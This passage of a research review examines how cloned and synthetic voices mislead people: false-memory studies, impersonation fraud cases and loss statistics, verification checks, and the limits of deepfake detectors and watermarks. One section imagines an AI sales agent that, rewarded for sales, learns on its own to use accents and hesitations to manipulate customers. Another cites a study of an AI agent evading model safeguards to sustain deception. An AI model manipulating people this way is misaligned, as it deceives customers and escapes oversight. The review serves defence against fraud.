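| Bribe, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, fake | 88% | – | 56% |
| Eating meat, real | 83% | – | 79% |

These figures come from the second and third experiments. Among people who saw the bribe video with noise over the incriminating words, about 10% judged the official guilty because of the video. So the specific warning removed about half of the fake confession's influence. In the first experiment, 54% of the 52 viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

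The researchers concede that using a fictional official may have confused the results. Nothing he did is true or false outside the story, so viewers may have answered as they would about a film villain, who is guilty in the story even though an actor plays him. This seems a serious problem, because someone judging a real official could ask what else is known about him.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a video of a fake witness accusing a local politician, with or without a warning. The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did. A synthetic voiceover that introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker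 with fraud convictions also reduced the video's effect, but the warning and voiceover together only about halved it.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. If people learn that the politician wasn't driving but not who was, they keep using the accusation because they have no other culprit. A warning about a cloned voice may work better with an explanation of who was really speaking and why.

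One comparison in this study changed only the witness's voice, using two stock synthetic voices, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent, to read the same script. British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable, less likely to be fake and more damaging to the politician. The researchers think people may notice the flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent.

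People can often remember which statements were fake if the videos were labeled. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, people watched videos of President Biden labeled as real or fake, and later correctly attributed 93.8% of the fake statements and 84.2% of the real ones. But people who remember that a message was fake may still be influenced by it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes viewers in two countries who mostly recognized that bizarre videos of politicians were fake, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them.

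### False memories from synthetic speech

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) is the closest thing to a test with cloned voices. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to fake scandals about two Irish politicians with tools he could find online. They presented the scandals to 443 people as text, synthetic audio or video, mixed with true stories, and asked whether people remembered the events. Anyone who claimed to remember a fake scandal was making a source error, because it had never happened and could only feel familiar from the experiment or similar news.

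*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports false memories in 6% of people who read the text, 14% of those who got audio or video, and 25% of those who saw a better video made with a paid service. If the participants were split evenly among the four formats, the eight-point gap between text and audio would have a margin of error of about eight points. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the fake videos were not consistently more effective than text.

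The audio version of one scandal also reduced people's willingness to vote for its target, Simon Harris, by 31%, more than the paid video did. The scandal about the other politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on votes in any format, so the effect may depend more on the story than the voice.

Earlier research on video is also mixed. Some people reported false memories in *Deepfake false memories*, a study of 682 people, but video didn't reliably produce more of them than text did. Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* reports that plain descriptions of nonexistent film remakes were about as effective as fake clips at producing false memories. A voice or a face may therefore add little to a well-chosen lie, at least when people are asked right away.

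People do not necessarily remember a vivid fake longer than a written account. *Deepfaking the Past*, by Soto-Sanfiel and Fu, compared written accounts with deepfakes of dead historical figures. People initially found the written accounts more truthful, and their memory of the deepfakes and belief in them faded faster.

### Testing it with a cloned voice

To test whether a clone misleads people after they have forgotten the warning that it was fake, researchers would need a voice the participants already know. They could clone a lecturer's voice, with the lecturer's consent, and test the lecturer's students. The students would hear 60 short, harmless opinions, 20 in real recordings of the lecturer, 20 in the clone and 20 in a stock voice. Each clip in the clone or stock voice would come with a notice that the lecturer never said those words, shown before the clip for half of them and after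 it for the other half.

Some students would take a surprise test ten minutes later and the rest a week later. They would read the opinions mixed with new ones and say whether each was one the lecturer had really expressed, a fake, or new. They would also rate how likely the lecturer was to hold it.

The important comparison is between the clone and the stock voice. If students only forget the notices, they should credit the lecturer with the stock voice's opinions as often as the clone's. If the remembered sound of the lecturer misleads them, they should make more errors with the clone, and the difference should grow over the week as they forget the notices. The multinomial model could separate this effect from guessing if each voice delivered equally plausible opinions.

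The ratings would show a sleeper effect if students believed more strongly after a week than after ten minutes that the lecturer held the faked opinions. Afterwards the researchers would have to tell the students which opinions were real. Murphy and colleagues did the same with their fake scandals, and in a follow-up with 300 people they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories.

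## How much harm have cloned voices done, and what does automation add?

In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suspected that someone was trying to trick him into sending money. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but everyone else on the call was fake. He paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), according to the Hong Kong police, whose account Arshad repeats.

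The case is only weak evidence about cloned voices, because the worker also saw faces, and the presence of several apparent colleagues made each one more believable. The fakes also played a different role than they do in a kidnapping call, because the worker was already suspicious and relied on the familiar voices and faces to settle his doubts.

### Politicians, officials and chief executives

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them to save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, admitted commissioning the calls and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. No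 published evidence seems to show that the calls kept anyone from voting.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that fraudsters were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that appeared to come from senior US officials. Two months later, news organisations reported a State Department cable about someone who had imitated the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts had failed. Unlike most families and many companies, people in such posts have staff who can ring the State Department to check.

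The largest sum comes from a case that no court has tried yet. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI.) Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested the three men between June and September, and the United States has asked for their extradition.

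The indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Prosecutors say someone would contact an employee while posing as the company's chief executive, ask for help with a confidential deal, and use AI to copy the executive's voice or image on calls. The supposed executive then sent the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, one of whom would give instructions for wiring the money. The conspirators allegedly played the lawyers too, so an employee who took them as independent confirmation was still dealing with the same group.

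Much of this was ordinary acting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from talking to their colleagues. The official release doesn't name any software or explain how the imitation worked, so people outside the case can't tell how much the cloned voices contributed.

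Prosecutors put the total at more than $129 million. The release lists six losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company, totalling $31.9 million, about a quarter of the $129 million. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* (2026) reports that the men targeted thousands of companies. If the other victims lost as much on average as those six, about 24 companies lost money. Prosecutors may have listed the bigger losses, which would mean there were more victims, but even 50 victims among 3,000 targets would be fewer than 2%.

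### What the loss figures measure

No official body seems to publish a figure for money lost to scams that use cloned voices. The available statistics cover scams of every kind or, at their narrowest, scams involving AI, which may use a chatbot, a fake photograph or a video advertisement instead of a cloned voice.

The broadest recent survey is Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with an industry-backed group called the Stop Scams Alliance. Of 5,173 US adults, 5.8% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, and their average loss was $4,371. Gallup scaled this up to the whole adult population:

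0.058 × 267 million adults × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

That is about 15 million victims, a fairly reliable figure. The dollar total is much less reliable because a few large losses dominate it. Half of the scams people described cost $500 or less. Only about 300 respondents were victims themselves, so one more who had lost $300,000 would have added roughly $15 billion to the national estimate. Gallup's 95% range for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

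Official totals are lower because most victims don't report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Gallup found that only 13% of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Its estimate of total losses is about four times the official one, less than the nearly eightfold gap that rate would suggest, because people reported 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more and only 3% of those under $125. The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses of at least $119 billion a year (Newser's *Americans May Be Losing $119B a Year to Scams* (2026)).

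In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams included "AI or a deepfake". That figure is based on 472 cases, so it represents fewer than 60 people and has a margin of error of three or four percentage points. Taking 12% of $68 billion would not give a reliable estimate of the cost of AI fraud, because the survey doesn't show whether the AI cases cost more or less than the others. It would be even less reliable as an estimate for voice cloning, since only 15% of all the scams began with a phone call.

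The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracked AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. The table combines the AI figures in PPC Land, a trade publication, with IC3's totals for each crime.

| Type of crime | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | All reported losses | Share |
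|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | almost $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
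| All crimes | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI losses. Fraudsters typically win a victim's trust over weeks of written messages, sometimes with fake videos of celebrities endorsing the investment. Distress calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. They may use a cloned voice on a follow-up call, or just an email written by a chatbot.

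Secondary reports sometimes get these numbers wrong. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) attributes $7.748 billion to distress scams and tech-support fraud against older people, but PPC Land gives the same figure as the total that people aged 60 and over lost to cybercrime of every kind. SecureWorld also describes the $30 million in business losses as having a "confirmed" AI component, but IC3 applied the AI label to any complaint in which the victim mentioned AI.

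The $30 million looks too low for a different reason. If the alleged $129 million were spread evenly over the 20 months in the indictment, a single gang would account for about $77 million in 2025 alone. Some of its victims were outside the United States, and the money may not have come in evenly. But some companies probably either didn't complain to IC3 or complained without mentioning AI.

### Why victims can't count clones

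SecureWorld and PPC Land both treat the FBI's figure as a minimum, reasoning that many victims never realise AI was involved. That is surely true of some. Operation Level Up, an FBI effort to warn people caught in cryptocurrency investment fraud, contacted 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them didn't yet know they were being scammed.

But people also report AI where there was none. In the scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human speech, and most took five of the eight human recordings for AI. Real victims usually judge the voice only after they learn of the fraud. By then they have already heard about voice cloning in the news, and it may or may not be the right explanation.

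How far these errors distort the count depends on how common clones really are. Let t be the true share of scam calls that used a clone. As in the listening tests, let H be the share of clone victims who say it was AI, and F the share of other victims who wrongly say so. Then:

reported share = Ht + F(1 − t)

Suppose victims recognize 50% of cloned calls (H) and mistake 5% of other scam calls for clones (F). If 2% of scam calls used a clone, victims would report 5.9%, almost three times the true share. If 30% did, they would report 18.5%, well below the true share. The two kinds of error cancel when the true share, t, equals F / (1 − H + F), which is about 9% here. So when clones are rare, even a few mistaken victims are enough to turn the supposed minimum into an overestimate.

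Estimating the true share from a survey result is no easier. If these error rates produced the 12% in Gallup's survey, the true share would be about 16%, but it would be 5% if F were 10% instead of 5%. Nobody has measured either rate among real victims.

Some published figures look implausible beside overall scam rates. CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026), a software company's article about Interpol's October 2026 campaign to warn the public about AI impersonation, states that about one person in ten has received a cloned voice message and that 77% of those people lost money. If so, nearly 8% of people have lost money to a cloned voice. That is more than the 6% of US adults who lost money to any scam in 2025, and about a third of the 24% who have ever lost money to one. CaraComp's figures may come from other countries or another period, but it's hard to believe that clones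 account for so many scam victims.

Family-emergency scams also predate voice cloning. The FTC reported in December 2018 that people had lost $41 million in a year to fraudsters posing as relatives or friends, up from $26 million the year before. Some victims supplied the name by asking whether the caller was their grandson. The harm that cloning adds therefore depends on how many more people it deceives, which neither Gallup nor the FBI could measure even if every victim could tell whether the voice was cloned.

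### From a call to a payment

A scam call has to get through several steps before it makes any money, and multiplying them together shows where cloning and automation matter. Let N be the number of people called and r the share who answer. As before, let a be the share of those who accept the caller as the person the caller claims to be, and p the share of those who then comply:

victims = N × r × a × p

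This leaves out people who comply without believing the caller. Bhatti and colleagues note that people in Tu and colleagues' experiment often went along with scam calls while saying they were suspicious. The table covers one month for a hypothetical gang.

| Invented campaign | Called | Answer | Accept the voice | Comply | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People call, using ordinary voices | 10,000 | 20% | 4% | 50% | 40 |
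| People call, using clones | 10,000 | 20% | 6% | 50% | 60 |
| Software calls, using a stock voice | 100,000 | 20% | 4% | 25% | 200 |
| Software calls, using clones | 100,000 | 20% | 6% | 25% | 300 |
| Software calls, using clones, after people and banks adapt | 100,000 | 10% | 4% | 12.5% | 50 |

Cloning mainly changes a, and in the table it raises the number of victims by half, whether people or software make the calls. Automation mainly changes N. The software is assumed to make ten times as many calls as people do but to be half as good at getting believers to pay, so the number of victims rises fivefold.

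The clone rows overstate how well the gang would do, because cloning a relative's voice takes a recording of the right person, the phone number of someone who loves them, and some idea of how the two are connected. If gathering these reduced the number of calls by a third, the advantage of cloning would disappear. That may be why most scammers don't imitate anyone in particular. In Gallup's survey they most often posed as tech support staff (19%), bank employees (15%), someone in government, politics or law enforcement (14%) or financial advisers (13%). Victims usually don't know what those people sound like.

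A gang that hopes to get $5 million from one company will readily spend a day finding recordings of the chief executive. The same research would rarely be worth doing to target a family that might send $500. Software that did both the research and the calling would make it worthwhile, and would probably matter more to ordinary families than better clones would.

In the last row of the table, fewer people answer, fewer of them believe the voice, and banks stop half of the payments. Each change is small, but together they cut the number of victims from 300 to 50.

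Very few scam attempts succeed. Gallup found that 41% of US adults face at least one attempt a day by phone, text, email or some other route. That implies at least 40 billion attempts a year against about 15 million victims, or fewer than one success in 2,000 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because people decided for themselves what counted as an attempt and most attempts were not calls. But it fits with Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), which describes Americans screening their calls and ignoring messages.

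### What automated callers can do

Automation also makes it profitable to seek small payments from people with little money, whom human callers would have skipped. In the third row of the table, software finds a victim in one call out of 500. If each victim loses $500, the median in Gallup's survey, a call brings in $1 on average. A gang that paid people $3 a call would lose money, even if its callers were twice as successful as the software. Software that cost 20 cents a call would make a profit.

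Few studies have tested automated scam calls. Bhatti and colleagues describe two. In controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues, an AI system held phone conversations and got participants to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. Badhe showed that an AI agent could keep up a deceptive conversation over many turns and get around safeguards in the underlying model. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* states its main result in its title. These experiments show that software can handle the conversation, so they bear on p. They don't show how many people would answer such a call from an unknown number, and people who have signed up for an experiment have less reason to hang up.

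The best-documented use of automation in actual fraud is in written conversations. SecureWorld, summarising the FBI report, says that criminals use chatbots to run thousands of personalised conversations at once, often over weeks or months. On the phone, AI systems would lose the speed that helped them in the written persuasion experiments, but they could still hold a thousand calls at the same time.

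A gang that automates every call still has to move the money. In the $129 million case, prosecutors accuse two of the three defendants of laundering the proceeds, which were wired to accounts in nine countries before the gang converted them to cryptocurrency. Software makes it easier to find victims, but accounts that can receive $5 million without attracting attention remain scarce. Banks can also sometimes stop the transfers. In 2025, an FBI team that works with them froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers that people reported in time for the team to try.

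### How alarmed to be

People alarmed by cloned voices can cite both experiments and fraud cases. When listeners weren't warned, hardly any of them questioned the cloned narrator's voice message. A few seconds of speech are enough to make a usable copy, and the software that talks to victims keeps getting cheaper. The Arup fraud and the one in the New York indictment may together have taken more than $150 million. If a gang can do that with a handwritten script and a few actors, a better-organised one with automated callers could presumably do more.

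Total fraud is rising as well. Losses reported to the FTC grew by 27% in 2025 and are up nearly 430% since 2020. But they had already reached $12.5 billion in 2024, so about three-quarters of the growth since 2020 came before 2025. Investment scams account for almost half of the current total. IC3 has no AI figures for 2024, so it can't yet say whether AI-related fraud is growing faster than the rest.

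The sceptical case is that a cloned voice improves only one step of a scam, and scams nearly always fail at some other step. Most people don't answer, many who do can ring their relative to check, and a bank may hold the payment. Suspicion also protects people, but it makes them doubt genuine calls too, such as one from a hospital about a test result or from a son who really has lost his phone.

The present evidence favours the sceptics on families but the alarmed on companies. Reported losses to cloned distress calls are small. Even if the true figure were twenty times higher, it would be about $100 million, or roughly half of one percent of what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025. A company can lose that much to a single gang, because one employee may be able to send millions in an afternoon.

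However, the money lost is a poor measure of the harm the family calls do. The sum Deborah Del Mastro lost doesn't reflect the hours she spent fearing for her daughter's life. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people whose household had lost money to a scam said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. No pollster seems to have asked the same question of people who took a call like hers but discovered the truth before paying, and loss statistics don't include them.

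The balance could also shift quickly, because the figures for families reflect what gangs found worthwhile in 2025, when a person usually had to choose the target, find the recording and hold the conversation.

### Persuasive voices without a crime

Companies and political campaigns can use synthetic voices to persuade people without impersonating anyone. They can license a celebrity's voice, choose a stock voice that tests well, or in principle match the voice to the listener. The listener knows, or could know, who is calling and what they want, but she may not know that someone picked the voice for its effect on her.

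The evidence here comes from the experiments on similar voices and the money game, which found real but modest effects. A modest effect can still be worth a lot to a large firm. If a company calls a million customers and a better voice raises the share who buy from 5% to 5.5%, it makes 5,000 extra sales, and no customer could tell that the voice made the difference. Companies have good reason to test different voices on their own calls, but little reason to publish the results. They also have a motive not to tell customers that the caller is a machine, because doing so sharply cut loan renewals in the Chinese field experiment.

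Whether this does harm depends on what the firm is promoting. A warm, familiar-sounding voice that gets more people to attend a cancer screening helps them. The same voice influences customers in the same way when a firm uses it to sell an expensive loan, and they find that influence just as hard to notice.

An AI system might also choose which voice to use. If a company puts an AI agent in charge of its sales calls, lets it adjust its accent, pace and hesitations, and rewards it for every sale, the agent could learn by trial and error that people in Glasgow buy more from a Scottish voice, or that a slight stammer makes customers patient. It could then exploit these facts without anyone at the company having decided to.

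No published study seems to have found an AI system using a human-sounding voice to persuade people of its own accord. The nearest evidence is two separate findings, that AI systems can persuade people in writing and that listeners take accents and hesitations as signs of a human speaker. Bhatti and colleagues had to script the hesitations in their synthetic voices because the commercial speech services they considered didn't produce them unprompted. These findings don't show that a system with control over its own voice would use such cues to persuade, but a reward for sales would push it in that direction.

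This would be harder to spot than a call in a daughter's cloned voice, which her parents can recognize as fake once they learn she was at work all day. Each call would sound ordinary, and the pattern would appear only across thousands of them. The company could look for it by comparing the settings its agent used on calls that ended in a sale with those on calls that didn't, and by checking whether the voice had started to change with the customer's age or accent.

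## What protects people when listening is not enough?

A voice that sounds like someone's daughter is evidence that the daughter is calling, but its strength depends on what else could have made the sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much. The listener starts with the odds she would give before hearing the voice. She multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the voice would sound right if the caller were genuine with how often it would if the caller were not:

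odds after = odds before × P(sounds right if genuine) / P(sounds right if not genuine)

Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same speaker" for 69% of real pairs recorded on separate occasions, 59% of pairs that included a clone, and 26% of pairs from two similar people. By this rough measure, listeners are about 2.7 times as likely (0.69/0.26) to give that answer for the real person as for a similar one, but only about 1.2 times as likely (0.69/0.59) to give it for the real person as for a clone.

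Suppose a woman gets a call from an unknown number. The caller says she is the woman's daughter, has lost her phone and needs money. From the story alone, the woman puts the odds that it's true at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then she notices that the voice sounds right. If the only alternative is a stranger with a similar voice, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.65 = 0.66, a probability of 40%. If the alternative is a clone, they rise only to 0.25 × 1.17 = 0.29, a probability of 23%.

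Most of Tang and Groh's listeners didn't know the voices, and a mother would be far better at ruling out strangers. If she accepted her daughter's real voice 95% of the time and a similar stranger's 2% of the time, she would be almost 50 times as likely to accept her daughter's voice as the stranger's. But if she also accepted 80% of good clones, she would be only 1.2 times as likely to accept her daughter's voice as a clone of it. Knowing the voice helps against a clone only to the extent that she can hear the software's mistakes.

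According to Yang and colleagues in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, the Bell Laboratories researchers who studied voice identification in 1944 hoped to measure how common each feature of speech was, because two recordings that share a rare feature are more likely to have the same speaker. Cloning undermines that reasoning, since software can copy rare features as well as common ones. Banks that identify customers by voice have the same problem. Tang and Groh expect voice identification systems to accept most clones, including some that human listeners would take for somebody else.

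### Checks that don't depend on the voice

A second-channel check confirms a caller's identity by a route the caller doesn't control, usually by phoning the person the caller claims to be on a saved number. The call goes to the real person's phone, so the quality of the clone no longer matters. Deborah Del Mastro finally discovered the hoax this way.

A code word helps during the call itself because it tests for something that a recording of the voice can't supply. Suppose a real daughter would remember the word nine times in ten and a fraudster would guess it once in a thousand. The right word is then 900 times more likely to come from the daughter. If the odds that she was the caller were 1 to 4 beforehand, the right word raises them to 225 to 1, and the wrong word lowers them to about 1 to 40. The wrong word is strong evidence against the caller but not proof, because frightened people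 forget things. An editor in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* hoped her own family would remember theirs. A parent who hears the wrong word should therefore ring their daughter back rather than just hang up.

Calling back to check a caller's identity is reliable only if the listener already has the number. *Robocalls* (2026), an analysis of automated calls, found that 33.6% of the US calls it examined included a number to ring, as did 1.8% of the international ones. Four of the five most common numbers in the US calls belonged to known scammers. Similarly, the gang in the $129 million case allegedly supplied the lawyers who confirmed the chief executive's instructions.

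Shared knowledge has stopped real impersonation attempts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a fraudster who imitated a Ferrari executive and gave up when the recipient asked a question only the real executive could answer. In a suspected deepfake case in Japan in 2026, a job applicant withdrew when the employer asked him to attend in person.

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter et al., 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 living in one facility in the northeastern United States. Many had already agreed on code words with their families or relied on phoning relatives. One woman had recently received a call from a man who addressed her as "Grandma." She told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

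None of this shows how often such checks work, because news reports and interviews favour the successes. Ho and colleagues propose testing a defence by comparing how many attacks fail with it and without it. Most scam attempts fail anyway, so if 95% of people with a code word refused to pay, the word might have made no difference. Ho and colleagues haven't run such a comparison, and nobody seems to have published a test of family code words against cloned voices.

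The experiments most relevant to family code words concern encrypted calls, where two people read aloud or compare a short code to check that nobody is intercepting the line. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) summarises them. In one, attackers got past the comparison 30% to 40% of the time because people checked hastily. In another, people made systematic errors under time pressure. A family code word is easier to check than a string of characters, so the error rates may not carry over, but a frightened parent would be at least as hasty.

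Pressure can also keep people from checking at all. Arshad reports that Del Mastro's caller ordered her not to speak, and the few words she heard in her daughter's voice gave her no chance to ask for a code word. He also kept her on the line for hours. A good rule for families is to treat a caller who forbids the check as having failed it, though a parent who believes her daughter is in danger may not dare to apply it.

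Politeness, like fear, can keep people from questioning a voice. For *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers interviewed people with one interviewer speaking in a synthetic voice. Nobody voiced suspicion during the interview. Afterwards, one participant said the voice "did seem pretty weird", but that he had trusted the researchers and gone along with it. Others thought it would have been wrong or uncomfortable to comment.

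Practice might make it easier to ask for a safe word under pressure. Stay Safe Online, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's website, recommends safe words and links to a simulation in which an AI voice may cry or shout at the user. Asking would also be less insulting if everyone in the family agreed to do it, even on routine calls.

Asking for a code word takes a genuine caller a few seconds, while the most common alternative, ignoring unknown numbers, can do much more harm. Many of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants ignored such calls on their families' advice, and some missed urgent medical messages as a result. The blind and partially sighted people interviewed for *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) often relied on the telephone to prove their identity to US government offices, because they couldn't use checks based on pictures. If officials stopped trusting voices without offering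 another accessible route, these people would lose more than most fraud victims do.

*PITCH* (2024) describes a way to check calls from people who share no secrets with the listener. The caller performs a vocal task that synthesis software might handle badly, and software labels the call if it seems fake. The tasks made both people and machines better at spotting fakes. But the study did not test the method on commercial cloning services such as ElevenLabs, and bank customers might dislike having to perform the tasks.

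### Software that detects clones

An automatic detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of recordings labelled real or synthetic. It scores each new recording and classifies it by whether the score falls above or below a cut-off, much as a listener does in signal detection theory. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake.

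The best detectors have very low error rates on standard tests. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.45% across 14 public test sets, the lowest of any public system at the time. In October 2026, two detectors from the company Neural Defend led a ranking by Podonos, a firm that keeps the correct answers secret. Each made three mistakes on 4,524 clips.

In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report their own company's first place, but the rest of the ranking, which they also reproduce, is a warning to anyone buying a detector. The commercial products wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of the real recordings as fake. Nine of the eleven detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, not far from guessing.

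Even the top scores may overstate how well the products work. The real clips came from three public speech collections, so a detector trained on those collections might score well partly by recognising how they sound. Most companies run their own software on the clips and send in the answers, and a company can see its score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone calls, but has published no results for them.

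Detectors do worse on speech from software that was missing from their training data. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a collapse in performance on eight such systems. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listening game was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time on two newer families of generator.

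A cut-off that works on one collection of speech can also fail badly on another. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a well-known detector trained on fakes from 2019, which had an equal error rate of 0.21% on similar material. With the same cut-off, the detector missed only 0.3% of the fakes in recordings of public figures from the internet, but it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech.

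The detector could still tell real speech from fake fairly well, with an equal error rate of 11.2% at the ideal cut-off for the new recordings. But finding that cut-off takes labelled examples, which a phone company doesn't have for future calls. Zhou and Wang tried estimating a better cut-off from unlabelled recordings, which reduced the share of genuine speech rejected to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% of the clips were fake, the same method let every fake through. It assumes a roughly even mix of real and fake, which would also be badly wrong for ordinary phone calls.

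### What a phone line does to detection

Phone networks compress speech, and compression can remove the traces that detectors look for. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that the error rate of a simple detector that used 36 measurements rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when they tested it on compressed speech. A version that used only four measurements of the vocal tract's lowest resonance had a higher error rate on clean speech (17.0%) but a slightly lower one on compressed speech (22.9%).

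Compression can make genuine speech seem fake, as well as hide fakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested neural codecs, which compress speech into a short code and use a neural network to rebuild it. At low data rates, two of the codecs mainly caused detectors to mistake genuine speech for fake. Rebuilt speech is partly synthetic even when a real person is talking. If phone services adopt such codecs, the callers with the poorest connections could face the most suspicion.

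In the most realistic test, Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), 80 people phoned call-centre agents, playing either honest customers or fraudsters using synthetic voices. The fraudsters used ten speech systems and either fed the sound directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. At a 1% false alarm rate, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

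Detectors improved a lot when they were trained on fakes that had passed through phone calls. With this training, a small network with 3.6 million parameters did about as well as one with 318 million on fakes fed directly into calls, but it did worse on fakes played through loudspeakers. A detector that small might run on an ordinary phone, without sending private calls to a company's servers.

Likelihood ratios put these results on the same scale as human judgment. The table shows how much each sign should raise the odds that a voice is a clone. The figures come from different recordings, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

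| Sign | How often it occurs with fakes | How often it occurs with real speech | Odds of a fake multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Groh's listeners say "different speaker" | 41% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Listeners told to expect fakes say "AI-generated" (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% | 1.9 |
| Microsoft's detector raises an alarm, loudspeaker | 76% | 1% | 76 |
| Microsoft's detector raises an alarm, direct feed | 88% | 1% | 88 |

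### Alarms when almost every call is genuine

Even an alarm that multiplies the odds of an attack by 88 can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Ho and colleagues give an example with 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of the attacks and lets 99% of honest interactions through would stop 90 attacks and interrupt 999 honest interactions. Only 8.3% of its 1,089 interventions would be against attacks.

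The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of the interactions were attacks, 47.6% of the interventions would be justified, and if 0.01% were, only 0.9% would be. If only one in a thousand honest people were interrupted, the share of justified interventions in the original example would rise from 8.3% to 47.4%, about the same increase as if attacks were ten times as common.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, somebody who takes five calls a day would get a false warning about every three weeks. Most people would soon ignore the warnings, and would probably ignore a true one too. Human listeners may also be less likely than some software to mistake a genuine caller for a fake. Sun and colleagues describe a comparison in which people recognised genuine recordings more often than several detectors did.

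A detector would be more useful as a second opinion on calls that already look suspicious. If a bank checks only callers who ask to move large sums to a new account, attacks make up a larger share of the calls it checks. An alarm need only prompt the bank to call the customer back on her saved number. Ho and colleagues consider this step worth many false alarms before a large transfer. A false alarm then delays an honest customer by a few minutes, whereas blocking her payment might make her miss the purchase of a house.

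### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that software hides in synthetic speech. It is too faint for people to hear, but a matching program can detect it. The program checks for the mark itself, while a detector has to infer from flaws in the sound that the speech is synthetic. Most systems add the mark after generating the speech, which makes the mark easy to damage.

*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) tested audio watermarks against many kinds of processing, and none survived them all. Neural codecs and noise-removal software were especially destructive. A neural codec compresses speech by keeping what matters for how it sounds and rebuilding the rest, so it tends to discard the inaudible detail that contains the watermark. A fraudster could use this processing to remove a watermark deliberately, and a phone app might remove one by accident.

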